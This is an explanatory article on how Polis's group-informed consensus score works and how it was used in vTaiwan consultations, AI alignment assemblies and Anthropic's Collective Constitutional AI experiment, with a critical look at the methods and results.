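# Polis group-informed consensus as a model for democratic input to AI

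## How Polis scores statements for agreement across opinion groups

Polis is an open-source web platform for finding out what large numbers of people think about a question. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software puts people who voted alike into opinion groups, then ranks the statements by a score called group-informed consensus, which is high only when every group tends to agree with the statement. The platform became known through vTaiwan, a process civic technologists set up in Taiwan to consult the public on new rules. From 2023, researchers and AI companies used it to let the public help decide how AI systems behave.

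The score addresses an old complaint about majority voting. If 70% of a population leans one way and 30% the other, the 70% can win every vote, and a list of the most popular proposals becomes a list of what the larger group wants. In open comment threads, hostile replies draw more replies, so the quarrels grow longest. The platform's makers had both problems in mind. Polis' *Motivation* explains that they dropped threads and direct replies so that newcomers would not face a tangled discussion, and that they refused to subtract downvotes from upvotes. A comment with 200 of each would have a net score of zero, which hides how much it split its readers.

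Colin Megill, Michael Bjorkegren and Christopher Small founded Polis as a Seattle start-up. Megill, whose background is in social science, told GeekWire that the Arab Spring and the financial crisis had made him wonder how web technology could help large groups coordinate.

AI developers run into the majority problem when they write rules for an assistant. One model serves everybody, so its developer has to settle on one policy for, say, questions about vaccines, even though the public holds views on vaccines that contradict each other. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) borrows its approach from peace negotiations, where mediators often start from the points that the opposed sides already share. Polis also drew interest inside AI companies. In a transcript on the website of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, OpenAI co-founder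 Wojciech Zaremba tells Audrey Tang, then the minister, that he mainly wants to discuss "learning from your experience with Polis".

Group-informed consensus is one measure of bridging, which means winning support from people who otherwise disagree. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has yet defined bridging with full rigour, and that different platforms measure the same intuitive idea in different ways.

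### From votes to opinion groups

The convener of a Polis conversation sets the question, recruits participants and moderates their statements. The convener normally writes some seed statements before voting opens, so that the first participants have something to vote on. Polis' *Seed Comments* recommends writing them on both sides of the issue. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) found a median of 23 seed statements per conversation across 119 conversations.

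Participants see one statement at a time and press agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statement in a box below, using fewer than 140 characters according to *Polis*, a page by The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that now maintains the software. There is no reply button, so someone who dislikes a statement can vote against it or write a separate one for others to vote on, but cannot answer its author. Tang says this leaves "no room for trolls to grow". Most people only vote, and The Computational Democracy Project puts the ratio of voters to writers at roughly ten to one.

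The votes go into the vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) gave the first full account of what the software does next. It codes an agree as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells stay empty because participants vote on only some of the statements. The median conversation in Gelauff's data had 332 participants and 128 statements, and the median number of votes per participant was about 32, so roughly three-quarters of the cells in a typical conversation are empty.

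Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes the statement received. If 60 people agreed, 20 disagreed and 20 passed, the average is 0.4, and Polis assigns 0.4 to everybody who never saw the statement, as a convenient guess. Filling cells this way pulls people who cast few votes towards the centre, because averages make up most of their row. To compensate, Polis multiplies each participant's distance from the centre by √(C/c), where C is the number of statements and c is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 32 of 128 statements is therefore placed twice as far from the centre as before. Polis excludes people with fewer than seven votes from the analysis, unless they have voted on every statement available to them. Small and colleagues call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

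A row of 128 numbers can't be drawn on a flat map, so the software reduces it to two with principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique. The technique finds the line through the data along which participants differ most. A statement weighs heavily in that line if the people who split over it also split, in the same way, over many others. The technique then finds a second line, at right angles to the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining difference. Each participant's positions on the two lines give a point on the map, and people who voted alike tend to sit close together. The map leaves out much of the variation in the votes. In Taiwan's consultation on Uber, which had a clear divide between the company's supporters and opponents, the two lines captured 22% and 6.2% of it.

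In the last step, Polis divides participants into groups using k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the others. A new number replaces the old one only after it scores best four times in a row. About three quarters of the conversations Gelauff examined ended with two groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes k-means as very old, simple and limited in the patterns it can find, but notes that people can interpret the result.

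Polis groups people by how similarly they vote, so two taxi drivers of the same age and party can land in different opinion groups. It needs no information about who participants are. The software also never processes the text of the statements, so it worked in Traditional Chinese without any adaptation.

### The score

For each opinion group, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

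(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The product is the group-informed consensus, which research papers usually call group-aware consensus. The formula uses only votes that people cast. The averages that fill the empty cells affect only where the group boundaries fall.

Adding 1 to the number of agrees and 2 to the number of votes keeps a few early votes from producing extreme estimates. With no votes, the estimate is 1/2. Two agrees out of two give 3/4 instead of 100%. The adjustment hardly matters once there are many votes, so 200 agrees out of 200 give 0.995. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the estimate exactly as much as a disagreement does. A group with 60 agrees, 20 disagrees and 20 passes gets 61/102, or 0.60. If the 20 who passed had never seen the statement, the estimate would be 61/82, or 0.74.

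Suppose a conversation has 1,000 participants, 700 in group A and 300 in group B, and everyone votes on two statements, X and Y.

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 |
| Y | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

Statement X has 690 supporters, 630 in group A and 60 in group B, while statement Y has 650 across both groups. A majority vote picks X. Polis instead multiplies the rates of agreement in the two groups, which gives about 0.18 for X (0.90 × 0.20) and 0.42 for Y (0.65 × 0.65), so Y ranks well ahead.

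Group size affects the score only slightly, through the smoothing, so the scores would be almost the same whether group B had 30 people or 3,000. Because every estimate is below 1, the product can never exceed the lowest estimate, so group B's 20% would limit X to about 0.20 even if group A were unanimous. This is deliberate. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents the score as a counter to the "tyranny of the majority". A small, united group can keep a statement from scoring well, and an option with 70 to 80% support in every group should do better than the favourite of a couple of large groups. According to the same page, the score can vary significantly with how the software draws the groups. This matters a good deal because each group has close to a veto.

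Ranking by score alone can put a statement with few votes near the top. Under the bare formula, a statement that nobody has voted on scores 0.25 in a two-group conversation, which is higher than X's score. One agree vote from each group raises it to 0.44, ahead of Y with its 650 supporters. A convener therefore has to look at the vote counts as well.

Scores from different conversations are not comparable, because the score depends on the number of groups. If 80% of every group agrees with a statement, the score is 0.8² = 0.64 with two groups and 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 with five. A cut-off such as "everything above 0.5" is therefore much stricter when the software finds more groups. The score is good for ranking statements within one conversation, at one moment, with one set of groups.

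### Taking the lowest group instead

Remesh, a commercial platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, calculates scores and forms groups differently from Polis. Its bridging score is the lowest approval rate in any group, and the convener normally chooses the groups beforehand. In their tests with the American public, Konya and colleagues grouped people by age, gender, religion, race and political party, among others. If 80% of Democrats, 75% of independents and 62% of Republicans approve of a response, and no other group has a lower approval rate, its score is 0.62.

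In the example above, the minimum is 0.20 for X and 0.65 for Y, so both rules rank Y higher. The rankings can differ when both groups mostly support a statement but one supports it more. A statement with 90% support in one group and 60% in the other scores higher on Polis's product than a statement with 70% in both (0.54 to 0.49), but lower on Remesh's minimum (0.60 to 0.70). This is because higher support in one group can make up for lower support in another under Polis's rule, but not under Remesh's. The minimum is also easier to interpret, since 80% support in every group gives a score of 0.80 however many groups there are.

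The choice of arithmetic is separate from the choice of groups, though. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) applied the minimum to groups that Polis had found from votes. Naming the groups beforehand makes sense where everyone knows the divide, as in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which reports on dialogues with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. It is harder to justify for a question like how an AI system should handle medical advice, where nobody can be sure in advance that age or party separates people. Polis finds the divide in the votes, but without extra data it cannot assure a convener that older people or Republicans approve of the result. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that Community Notes, a related bridging system used for crowd-sourced fact-checking on X,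 also learns its divides from participants' behaviour.

### Which statement a participant sees next

With so much of the vote matrix empty, a statement's score depends partly on who had the chance to vote on it. Participants do not choose. Polis runs a weighted lottery each time someone finishes a vote, and The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* lists what raises a statement's chances: it helps to place people on the opinion map, it looks likely to build consensus, it is new, and few people have passed on it. Gelauff recovered the exact weights from the source code:

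a = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

p = (passes + 1) / (votes + 2)

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−votes/5))]²

The chance that a statement comes up next is its priority divided by the total priority of all statements still open to that participant. E stands for extremity, which is how far from the centre of the map the software would place an imaginary participant whose only vote was to agree with the statement. It is large for statements that separate the groups. The final factor is a novelty bonus that starts at 9 for a statement without votes, falls to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten, and then approaches 1.

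Squaring makes the differences large. At equal extremity, a brand-new statement has about ten times the priority of one with ten agrees and ten disagrees. If those ten disagrees were passes instead, the older statement's priority would be almost three quarters lower still. Passes therefore reduce priority more than disagreements do, although the two count equally in the score. The reasoning is that people pass on unclear or irrelevant statements, but the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges an ongoing dispute over whether they also pass on expert opinions because of the technical language. A few early passes can leave an expert's statement with hardly any further votes.

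Agreement raises a statement's priority and disagreement lowers it, so the lottery tends to draw statements that are already popular, which then collect more votes. This helps in finding common ground but leaves less evidence about the other statements. Before January 2018, every statement had the same chance of being drawn, and a bug made the chances roughly equal again from March 2025 to July 2026.

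## Consultations in Taiwan and about AI, and what became of their results

vTaiwan grew out of a protest. In spring 2014, students and activists occupied Taiwan's parliament to stop a trade agreement with China, in what became known as the Sunflower Movement. That December Jaclyn Tsai, a government minister, went to a hackathon run by g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteer programmers who had helped the protesters. She asked them for a platform on which the whole country could discuss policy, and they built vTaiwan.

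Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) describes a four-stage process. People propose an issue at a weekly meeting, and it goes ahead only if both the volunteers and a government body take it up. About a month of online questions and voting follows, with Polis as the voting tool. Officials, experts and affected groups then hold a live-streamed meeting to discuss the statements that won broad agreement and those that divided participants. Finally, the organisers turn the "rough consensus" into a guideline or a draft bill. Polis handles only part of the second stage, and its results set the agenda for the meeting where the bargaining takes place.

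Accounts differ on who ran vTaiwan. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* names a government unit, the Public Digital Innovation Service, and says that officials have to take part. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reported that g0v built the platform and still ran it, and that the government was free to ignore the results. Audrey Tang, a g0v contributor who became digital minister in 2016, supports the second account. In an interview on archive.tw (2020), Tang described a separate network inside the ministries as "vTaiwan-inspired", with career civil servants as its main facilitators. The rule that officials must take part probably applies to that network rather than to vTaiwan. Still, vTaiwan was never fully independent, because the government funded it and a government-affiliated law institute helped volunteers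 put proposals into plain language.

Officials promised to respond to the results of a consultation, but not necessarily to adopt them. In an interview on archive.tw (2016), Tang said cabinet members made the decisions, "informed by" the earlier stages. Elsewhere, Tang said public servants reply to statements one by one, but only to those with broad consensus across the opinion groups.

### The Uber consultation of 2015

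Uber let private car owners carry paying passengers without a taxi licence. Taxi drivers objected, and Taiwan's ministries of transport, finance and economy disagreed. According to Tang, vTaiwan's existing process did not work for the Uber dispute because the process's legitimacy depended on all the domestic stakeholders showing up and agreeing on a working group. The organisers tried Polis instead.

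The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers through their associations and bought Facebook advertisements to reach men and women across the country. Voting ran from mid-July to mid-August 2015. In *Sorting a Public*, Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 statements, or about 27 votes per person. (A data page for the conversation, *UberX 自用車載客*, lists 197 statements.) Only about 100 people wrote anything. Moderators rejected many statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Small and colleagues also dropped people with too few votes, which left them with 98 statements and 1,238 participants.

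The software found four opinion groups on the first day, three on the second and two on the third. Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* includes translated excerpts from a 2016 post in which Tang described the two sides. In one group, 75% wanted Taipei to cancel Uber's company registration. In the other, 77% preferred to call an Uber when they were not in a hurry, even when there were plenty of taxis.

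Both groups nevertheless agreed on a good deal. The best-known statement was that the government should use Uber's arrival to make the taxi industry improve its management and quality control, so that taxi passengers and drivers would enjoy the same standard of service. It had 95% support across all groups, according to *We dream of a consensus-based politics* (2019). MIT Technology Review counted seven statements with almost universal approval, including calls for fair regulation, registration of private passenger vehicles, and freedom for drivers to join several fleets.

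The organisers say participants wrote milder statements because they could see which ones appealed to both sides. Tang gives the example of the group that first wanted Uber's registration cancelled. A week later, 87% of the group backed the more moderate view that the ministry should actively outlaw unlicensed passenger vehicles.

The timestamps that Moats and Tseng published fit this example badly. A moderator entered what looks like the same "moderate" statement on 30 June, two weeks before voting opened and more than two weeks before the demand to cancel the registration. The moderator's first ten statements also included one on insurance for Uber drivers and one on letting drivers work for several companies, and both ideas later appeared among the points of consensus. Participants may therefore have found much of their common ground in statements the convener supplied. The 95% statement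 better supports the organisers' account, since Tang credits it to a participant, Irvin Chen.

The case also provides little evidence about group-informed consensus as a formula, because a statement with 95% support in every group will come near the top of almost any ranking, including a simple majority vote. According to Tang's post, Polis listed statements by approval rate, and Chen's appeared under a tab called "Majority Opinion".

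The results went to a live-streamed meeting on 27 August 2015. Shareable reports that 1,875 people attended, including representatives of Uber, the ministries, Taipei's largest taxi operator and a drivers' association. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its liability insurance with the transport minister. The taxi operator promised better service in exchange for prices that could vary with demand. On 23 May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. In July, new rules dropped the requirement to paint every taxi yellow and allowed high-end app-based services that did not undercut taxis on price.

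This did not end the conflict, and the authorities were fining more Uber drivers in 2016 than before. But Uber did eventually begin to follow the rules. Tang says that it now operates as a registered taxi fleet that never charges less than the metered fare, and that the same change in the law lets rural co-operatives use apps to carry passengers for pay. The regulation matches the consensus closely enough that the consensus very likely had some influence. It is impossible to tell from a single case how much of the result came from Polis and how much from the face-to-face bargaining or the fines.

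### How moderators and the software shaped the dispute

Moats and Tseng looked at how the Uber conversation developed day by day. They drew a series of network maps linking each participant to the statements they agreed with, and read the statements alongside the maps.

Researchers found that the convener influenced the Uber consultation throughout. The opening question was whether Uber needed to obey the same laws as taxi companies, which invites a yes-or-no answer. When a participant proposed treating Uber as an IT company, the moderator soon added a statement that it belonged to the service industry. The moderator also deleted several long comments that accused the government of failing to enforce existing law. A shorter version, probably the moderator's, remained. Its claim was that the government should simply suspend Uber and that citizens need not give their opinions, and it received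 more disagree votes than any other statement. People who objected to holding a consultation could only say so in a statement within it.

The division into two opinion groups also obscured a lot of overlap. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked Uber's low prices and flexible work, and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted compulsory insurance and compliance with local rules. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing participants two camps helped to harden the division. The software began consistently showing two groups slightly before the new statements turned into an argument over whether Uber was any good.

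That is thin evidence for a causal claim, as the two researchers recognise. The split may only reflect a division already present in the votes. Their maps also leave out disagree votes, so they will tend to show less polarisation than Polis does. Still, the number of groups is a choice that affects the results, and Moats and Tseng suggest that Polis could always look for at least three. A third group would give participants a less binary picture, and it would also get its own near-veto over the score.

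### Who turned up, and what became law

Participants in vTaiwan selected themselves. According to Participedia, this probably left out poorer and less educated people. Bertelsmann Stiftung finds that the demanding, technical process favours educated and tech-savvy people.

The organisers have two replies. The first is that Polis is meant to find distinct groups and the opinions they share, not to tally numbers, as the Uber page told participants. This has some merit, but it helps only the groups that show up, because people who never hear about the conversation cannot block anything. The second reply, which Tang gives in *Conversation with OpenAI* from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, is that anyone can help set the agenda online, and a randomly selected group then works out the consensus on the most controversial questions. Taiwan reserves random selection for those questions because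 it is expensive.

The second complaint is that the results are not binding. Rules for online alcohol sales had been stalled for about four years when some 450 people discussed them on vTaiwan in March 2016. Within weeks they recommended limiting sales to a few platforms, accepting only credit cards, and having buyers collect their orders at convenience stores. The government put these recommendations into a draft bill by late April. Then a new administration took office and withdrew every pending bill, and this one was never reintroduced. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped start vTaiwan, told MIT Technology Review that it was "a tiger without teeth". The g0v co-founder C.L. Kao warned that ignored recommendations would make the process look like "openwashing", a pretence of transparency.

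The success rate usually quoted for vTaiwan is somewhat doubtful. In August 2018 its website listed 26 cases and said that 80% had led to "decisive government action". Later sources claim more. Participedia says the government carried out over 80% of vTaiwan's proposals, and *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) credits it with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation, the same as the number of cases listed in 2018. Tang gave OpenAI a much lower figure of half a dozen laws and regulations, which is still a respectable record for a volunteer project.

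Government interest was fading by then. The administration used vTaiwan only for digital-economy issues, reasoning that people who care about those issues are comfortable online. Kao thought it should have used vTaiwan for pension and labour reform as well. Karen Yu, a legislator in the governing party, said vTaiwan had come "close to death" at times. Participedia counted 30 issues in 2021, only four more than the website had in 2018.

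The method did better inside the government. By January 2020 the ministries' own network had handled 60 cases, about two a month. Join, a government petition platform that also uses Polis, had nearly five million users in 2018, compared with 200,000 people who had ever taken part in vTaiwan. Participating agencies must respond point by point to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures, although they can still reject the petition.

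One Join petition proposed caning as a punishment for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. More than 10,000 people voted, and they split into supporters, opponents and a third group who thought caning too lenient. The statements that everyone accepted were about prevention, such as alcohol locks in cars, and did not answer the petitioners' question about caning. MIT Technology Review takes this to mean that people had realised they were asking the wrong question. A less flattering explanation is that a search for agreement leaves out disputed questions, whether or not anyone has changed their mind about them.

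### The 2024 workshop on AI rules

vTaiwan turned to AI regulation in December 2024, in a consultation with the Taiwan Network Information Center that was meant to inform a planned Basic Law on Artificial Intelligence. Yang and Bachmann, who helped to design the format, report that 104 people voted on Polis and 44 attended a workshop in Taipei on 20 December. The two sets of people overlapped. The attendees invited themselves, and nobody collected demographic data.

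Polis divided the 104 voters into five opinion groups, averaging about 21 people each. With groups that small, a handful of people can noticeably change an estimate of agreement, and the score multiplies five such estimates together. The moderator showed the workshop participants the group-informed consensus, but they discussed the five statements that had divided the online voters most. They rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) before and after discussing it.

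Many of them changed their answers. On whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes, the average rose from −0.17 to 0.69. On whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, 53% changed their answers, and the average fell from −0.03 to −0.34. Yang and Bachmann conclude that deliberation reduced polarisation and built consensus. This is a generous reading, because their consensus index rose only from 0.41 to 0.43 on the stereotypes statement, there was no comparison group, and they acknowledge that the live display of votes could have pulled people towards the prevailing view. They do not trace any provision of the planned law back to the workshop.

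The workshop is better seen as a sensible use of Polis than as a test of public opinion. Participants spent an afternoon discussing the disagreements that the score ranks low.

### Alignment assemblies

In their 2023 conversation, Tang advised OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba and his colleague Arka Dhar to have an outside body that people trust host the process. Tang also said the company should promise in advance to answer, for example, the ten statements with the highest group-informed consensus, and that breaking this promise would make the exercise look like a survey for show. Dhar, who had tried Polis inside the company, said that everyone agrees with a generic statement but agreement falls as details are added. Tang accepted this, but said bland statements are useful early on because they show that agreement is possible. To get beyond them, Tang said, a conversation needs three or four weeks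 and some carefully written seed statements.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded in early 2023, was already planning something similar. It calls its processes alignment assemblies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five for 2023, with different partners and different tools:

- Participants from the White House's Summit for Democracy gave their views on generative AI and democracy. Tang showed OpenAI a Polis conversation from around the summit, apparently this one. The statement that split it most was that people who warn of AI killing everyone are just adding to the hype.
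- Taiwan's digital ministry adapted the vTaiwan process to generative AI, and Tang planned to use Polis for the online part. The results were to shape a government ideas competition and feed into policy.
- Anthropic used Polis to gather principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them.
- OpenAI's assembly asked the American public which risks of language models to measure and reduce. It used a different tool, AllOurIdeas.
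- The Creative Commons Foundation asked how it should respond to the use of openly licensed work in AI training.

The OpenAI assembly is the best documented of these, apart from Anthropic's. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) describes how 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, took part over two weeks in June. They used AllOurIdeas, which shows people two statements at a time, asks which they prefer, and ranks all the statements by wins and losses. Of the 136 statements, 92 came from the organisers and 44 from participants, including all of the top five. The highest-ranked statement was a worry about over-reliance on systems that people do not understand, and the lowest-ranked was a call to drop regulation and let AI "run wild".

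This design fixed vTaiwan's recruitment problem but gave up bridging. AllOurIdeas does not look for opinion groups, so its ranking would not reveal a minority that strongly disagreed. The report concludes that people want regulation, and most of its participants probably did. Polis could have shown whether the people who disliked regulation shared any of the other priorities. Moderation also narrowed the range of views, as it had in Taiwan. The organisers removed statements they could not act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all.

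OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant joining a discussion with six participants and responding to the report, and it did both. In its response, OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needs more thorough evaluation and pointed to work it was already doing, including a network of outside testers and a grant programme. It did not name anything it would change because of the result. Tang's standard was a point-by-point answer, and OpenAI's few paragraphs of general support fell well short of that.

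Taiwan's ministry did not use Polis for every consultation either. In March 2024 it brought together 447 citizens for the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, to discuss how AI could help against false information and deepfakes. They met in small groups on the lab's video platform and discussed policy options they were given.

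### OpenAI's grants and later surveys

OpenAI announced the grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, in May 2023 and awarded $1 million across ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. Bridging took more than one form among these teams. One team, from vTaiwan and the British policy institute Chatham House, adapted the vTaiwan process to questions about AI. Konya and colleagues, another team, used Remesh's lowest-group score. Their policies for how an AI assistant should handle topics such as medical advice won the support of at least 75% of Americans in their tests, and at least 70% in every group they checked.

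OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* reports that the teams struggled to recruit people across the digital divide, to produce one coherent result from diverse viewpoints, and to make their processes transparent enough. vTaiwan had long drawn the first complaint. Bridging scores are meant to solve the second problem, but it evidently remained hard with the scores available. OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team in January 2024 to continue the work.

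In 2025 OpenAI asked the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with the document, found broad agreement and used the data to inform changes. This gave the public more direct influence on a company's rules than the 2023 assembly did. But OpenAI was checking opinion against a text it had already written, whereas Polis participants can put their own proposals to a vote. The Collective Intelligence Project moved on to an international programme called Global Dialogues. It is not clear that either effort still used a bridging score to decide which views should count.

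## Anthropic's test of a model trained on principles the public chose

Anthropic's 2023 alignment assembly is the only case in which group-informed consensus determined what went into a language model's training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project. The blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2023) announced the results and explained many of the decisions. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues published the full account in 2024 under the same title.

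The experiment used Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic had already developed. A model writes two responses to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a written principle, for example that responses should not be threatening. A preference model learns from many such choices which responses the principles favour, and its scores serve as the reward in further training. The model still learns to be helpful from human ratings. The list of principles is called the constitution, and Anthropic's employees had written it before this experiment. The constitution is plain text, so other people can write a different one, which is why the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) says it chose the method.

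### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Two screening questions limited the sample to people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Participants then used a modified version of Polis, in which they had to vote 30 times before they could write a statement. This requirement reduced duplicate and nonsense statements.

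Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 per person, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement. Moderators kept 275 statements, removing duplicates, insults, nonsense and anything a constitution could not put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. Polis found two opinion groups.

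The researchers ranked the 275 statements by group-informed consensus and worked down the list. By their count, Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they stopped once the selected public statements also contained 95. The cut-off was a score of 0.723. With two groups, a statement could reach that score with about 85% agreement in each, or 95% in one and 76% in the other. It could not qualify if more than about 28% of either group disagreed or passed.

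Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by score and included enough to roughly match the length of Anthropic's document, because they knew the training worked with a constitution of similar size and density. This was a sensible engineering reason for the cut-off, but it had nothing to do with what the public wanted. The median statement scored 0.70, missing the cut-off by little more than one percentage point of agreement in each group. The surviving statements received an average of at most 139 votes each. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 70 votes per group, which gives a margin of error of roughly eight points on an 85% agreement rate, so chance probably decided many of the cases near the cut-off.

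Three researchers then independently looked for statements that repeated each other, and settled their differences by discussion. For example, participants had written that "AI should be adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities", that it "should be accessible for people with disabilities", and that it should be understanding of them. The researchers merged these three statements into one and put it in the format required for the grader model, as an instruction to prefer whichever response is "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". It became number 14 of the 75 principles in the final public constitution.

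The merged statement kept the meaning of the three originals well, but participants had voted only on the originals. Merging also reduced an idea several people had proposed to one line, the same space given to the principle that the model should choose whichever response "is more convenient".

### Choices the researchers made

Apart from the cut-off, the researchers made at least eight decisions that could have changed the result. They were unusually open about this.

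| Decision | What they did | Their defence |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Recruited only US adults | It was a manageable first step, and several team members were based in the US |
| Screening | Required familiarity with generative AI | Pilots without the filter brought in off-topic text |
| Platform | Chose Polis over AllOurIdeas and Remesh | Both organisations had already worked with the Polis team |
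| Seed statements | Wrote 21, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution | Pilot participants without examples were confused, and 21 seeds among 275 statements were unlikely to matter |
| Moderation | Removed about three-quarters of submissions | They applied criteria fixed in advance |
| Duplicates | Merged similar statements | People may repeat an idea simply because Polis never showed them the earlier version |
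| Wording | Rewrote statements as instructions | The training format required it, and they changed as little as they could |
| Weighting | Gave every principle the same weight | They offer none, and accept that people care more about some principles than others |

The team built a prototype in AllOurIdeas, which has no bridging score, before switching to Polis at the last minute.

Huang and colleagues assume that the screening did not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That figure is weaker support than it appears, because the screening required people to have both read about generative AI and talked about it, which is much more than having heard of ChatGPT. The sample matched the population on four characteristics, which did not include race because the survey company's tools could not track it. It did not match the population on interest in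 AI, which seems at least as relevant.

The seed statements mattered more than the researchers thought. Nine of the 75 public principles, a modest but significant share, trace back to seeds, and five of those nine came from seeds inspired by Anthropic's constitution. One is the principle on the human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment. Anthropic presents it as an example of a public principle that resembles its own, but the resemblance is expected because the researchers had supplied it. The seeds still had to win votes like any other statement, and most of them failed.

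Anthropic's team merged duplicate statements but was not sure that this was the right decision, since keeping them would "in some sense" have preserved majority opinion better. Participants' ten statements on objectivity and bias became four principles. Anthropic's own constitution contains a lot of repetition, including six uses of the word "harmless", so its employees could stress what mattered to them by repeating it in a way that the public could not.

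### What the public list left out

Many of the rejected statements were unpopular with nearly everybody, so any reasonable ranking would have dropped them. Huang and colleagues mention proposals that AI should have emotions, that it should be an ordained minister, and that it should not give advice.

The researchers give two examples of statements that divided the groups, both of them seed statements. One put the common good ahead of individual preferences and rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The researchers had labelled eight of their 21 seeds as potentially controversial, including ones on free speech, marginalised communities, historical injustice and support for democracy. None of the eight appears in recognisable form in the public constitution. The closest match is a principle against expanding on conspiracy theories.

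A developer has to settle these questions anyway, because users will ask for things that serve them but may harm others, and the model has to respond somehow even if the constitution doesn't address the conflict. Some of the 75 principles also conflict with each other. One favours responses that go along with the conversation "without filter", while others favour the least harmful, least toxic or least scary response. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

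About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlap with Anthropic's, a rough figure the researchers reached by giving each principle a one- or two-word label and comparing the labels. The public list puts more weight on objectivity, balance and accessibility, and more often describes behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints both lists. Anthropic's constitution has separate rules against offering medical, legal and financial advice, and the public's has none. The last 15 principles in Anthropic's constitution mostly concern the AI's own desires and long-term danger, including self-preservation and a wish for power. The public list has only a few principles on these subjects, and none on self-preservation.

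Participants may have disagreed with Anthropic about these things, but in some cases they probably never thought of them, and a bridging score can only rank statements that someone has written. The researchers did not show participants examples of model behaviour or let them discuss the question with each other, and they suggest both as improvements.

### How the two models differed

Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, its smaller model at the time. One used the public constitution and the other, the standard model, used Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the data, settings and random seeds.

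| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, language understanding and knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The first three rows show no meaningful difference. The Elo scores, which use a rating system borrowed from chess, come from paid raters who talked to two models at once and picked the response they preferred.

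The harmlessness result is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues label it inconsistently. They call the measure "harmfulness" in their table and harmlessness in their text, then conclude that people found the standard model slightly more helpful. The measure is most likely harmlessness, with a higher score being better, since they describe calculating win rates for harmlessness. In that case, raters found the standard model slightly safer. The 22-point gap is small, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale, and Huang and colleagues call it "only just statistically significant". It is still the only significant difference in the human ratings, and it probably counts against the public model, but in their abstract they describe the models as equivalent on this test. A December memo for policymakers with the same title as the blog post, Anthropic's *Collective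 Constitutional AI* (2023), had also reported that people found the two models equally helpful and harmless.

The public model showed less bias on BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question about people doesn't include enough information to answer it. Its bias scores were lower on all nine social dimensions tested, with especially large reductions for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic described the overall difference as "clear but small". The public principle on disability is a plausible cause of the reduction for disability, but the cause of the reduction for physical appearance is less clear, since no public principle mentions appearance.

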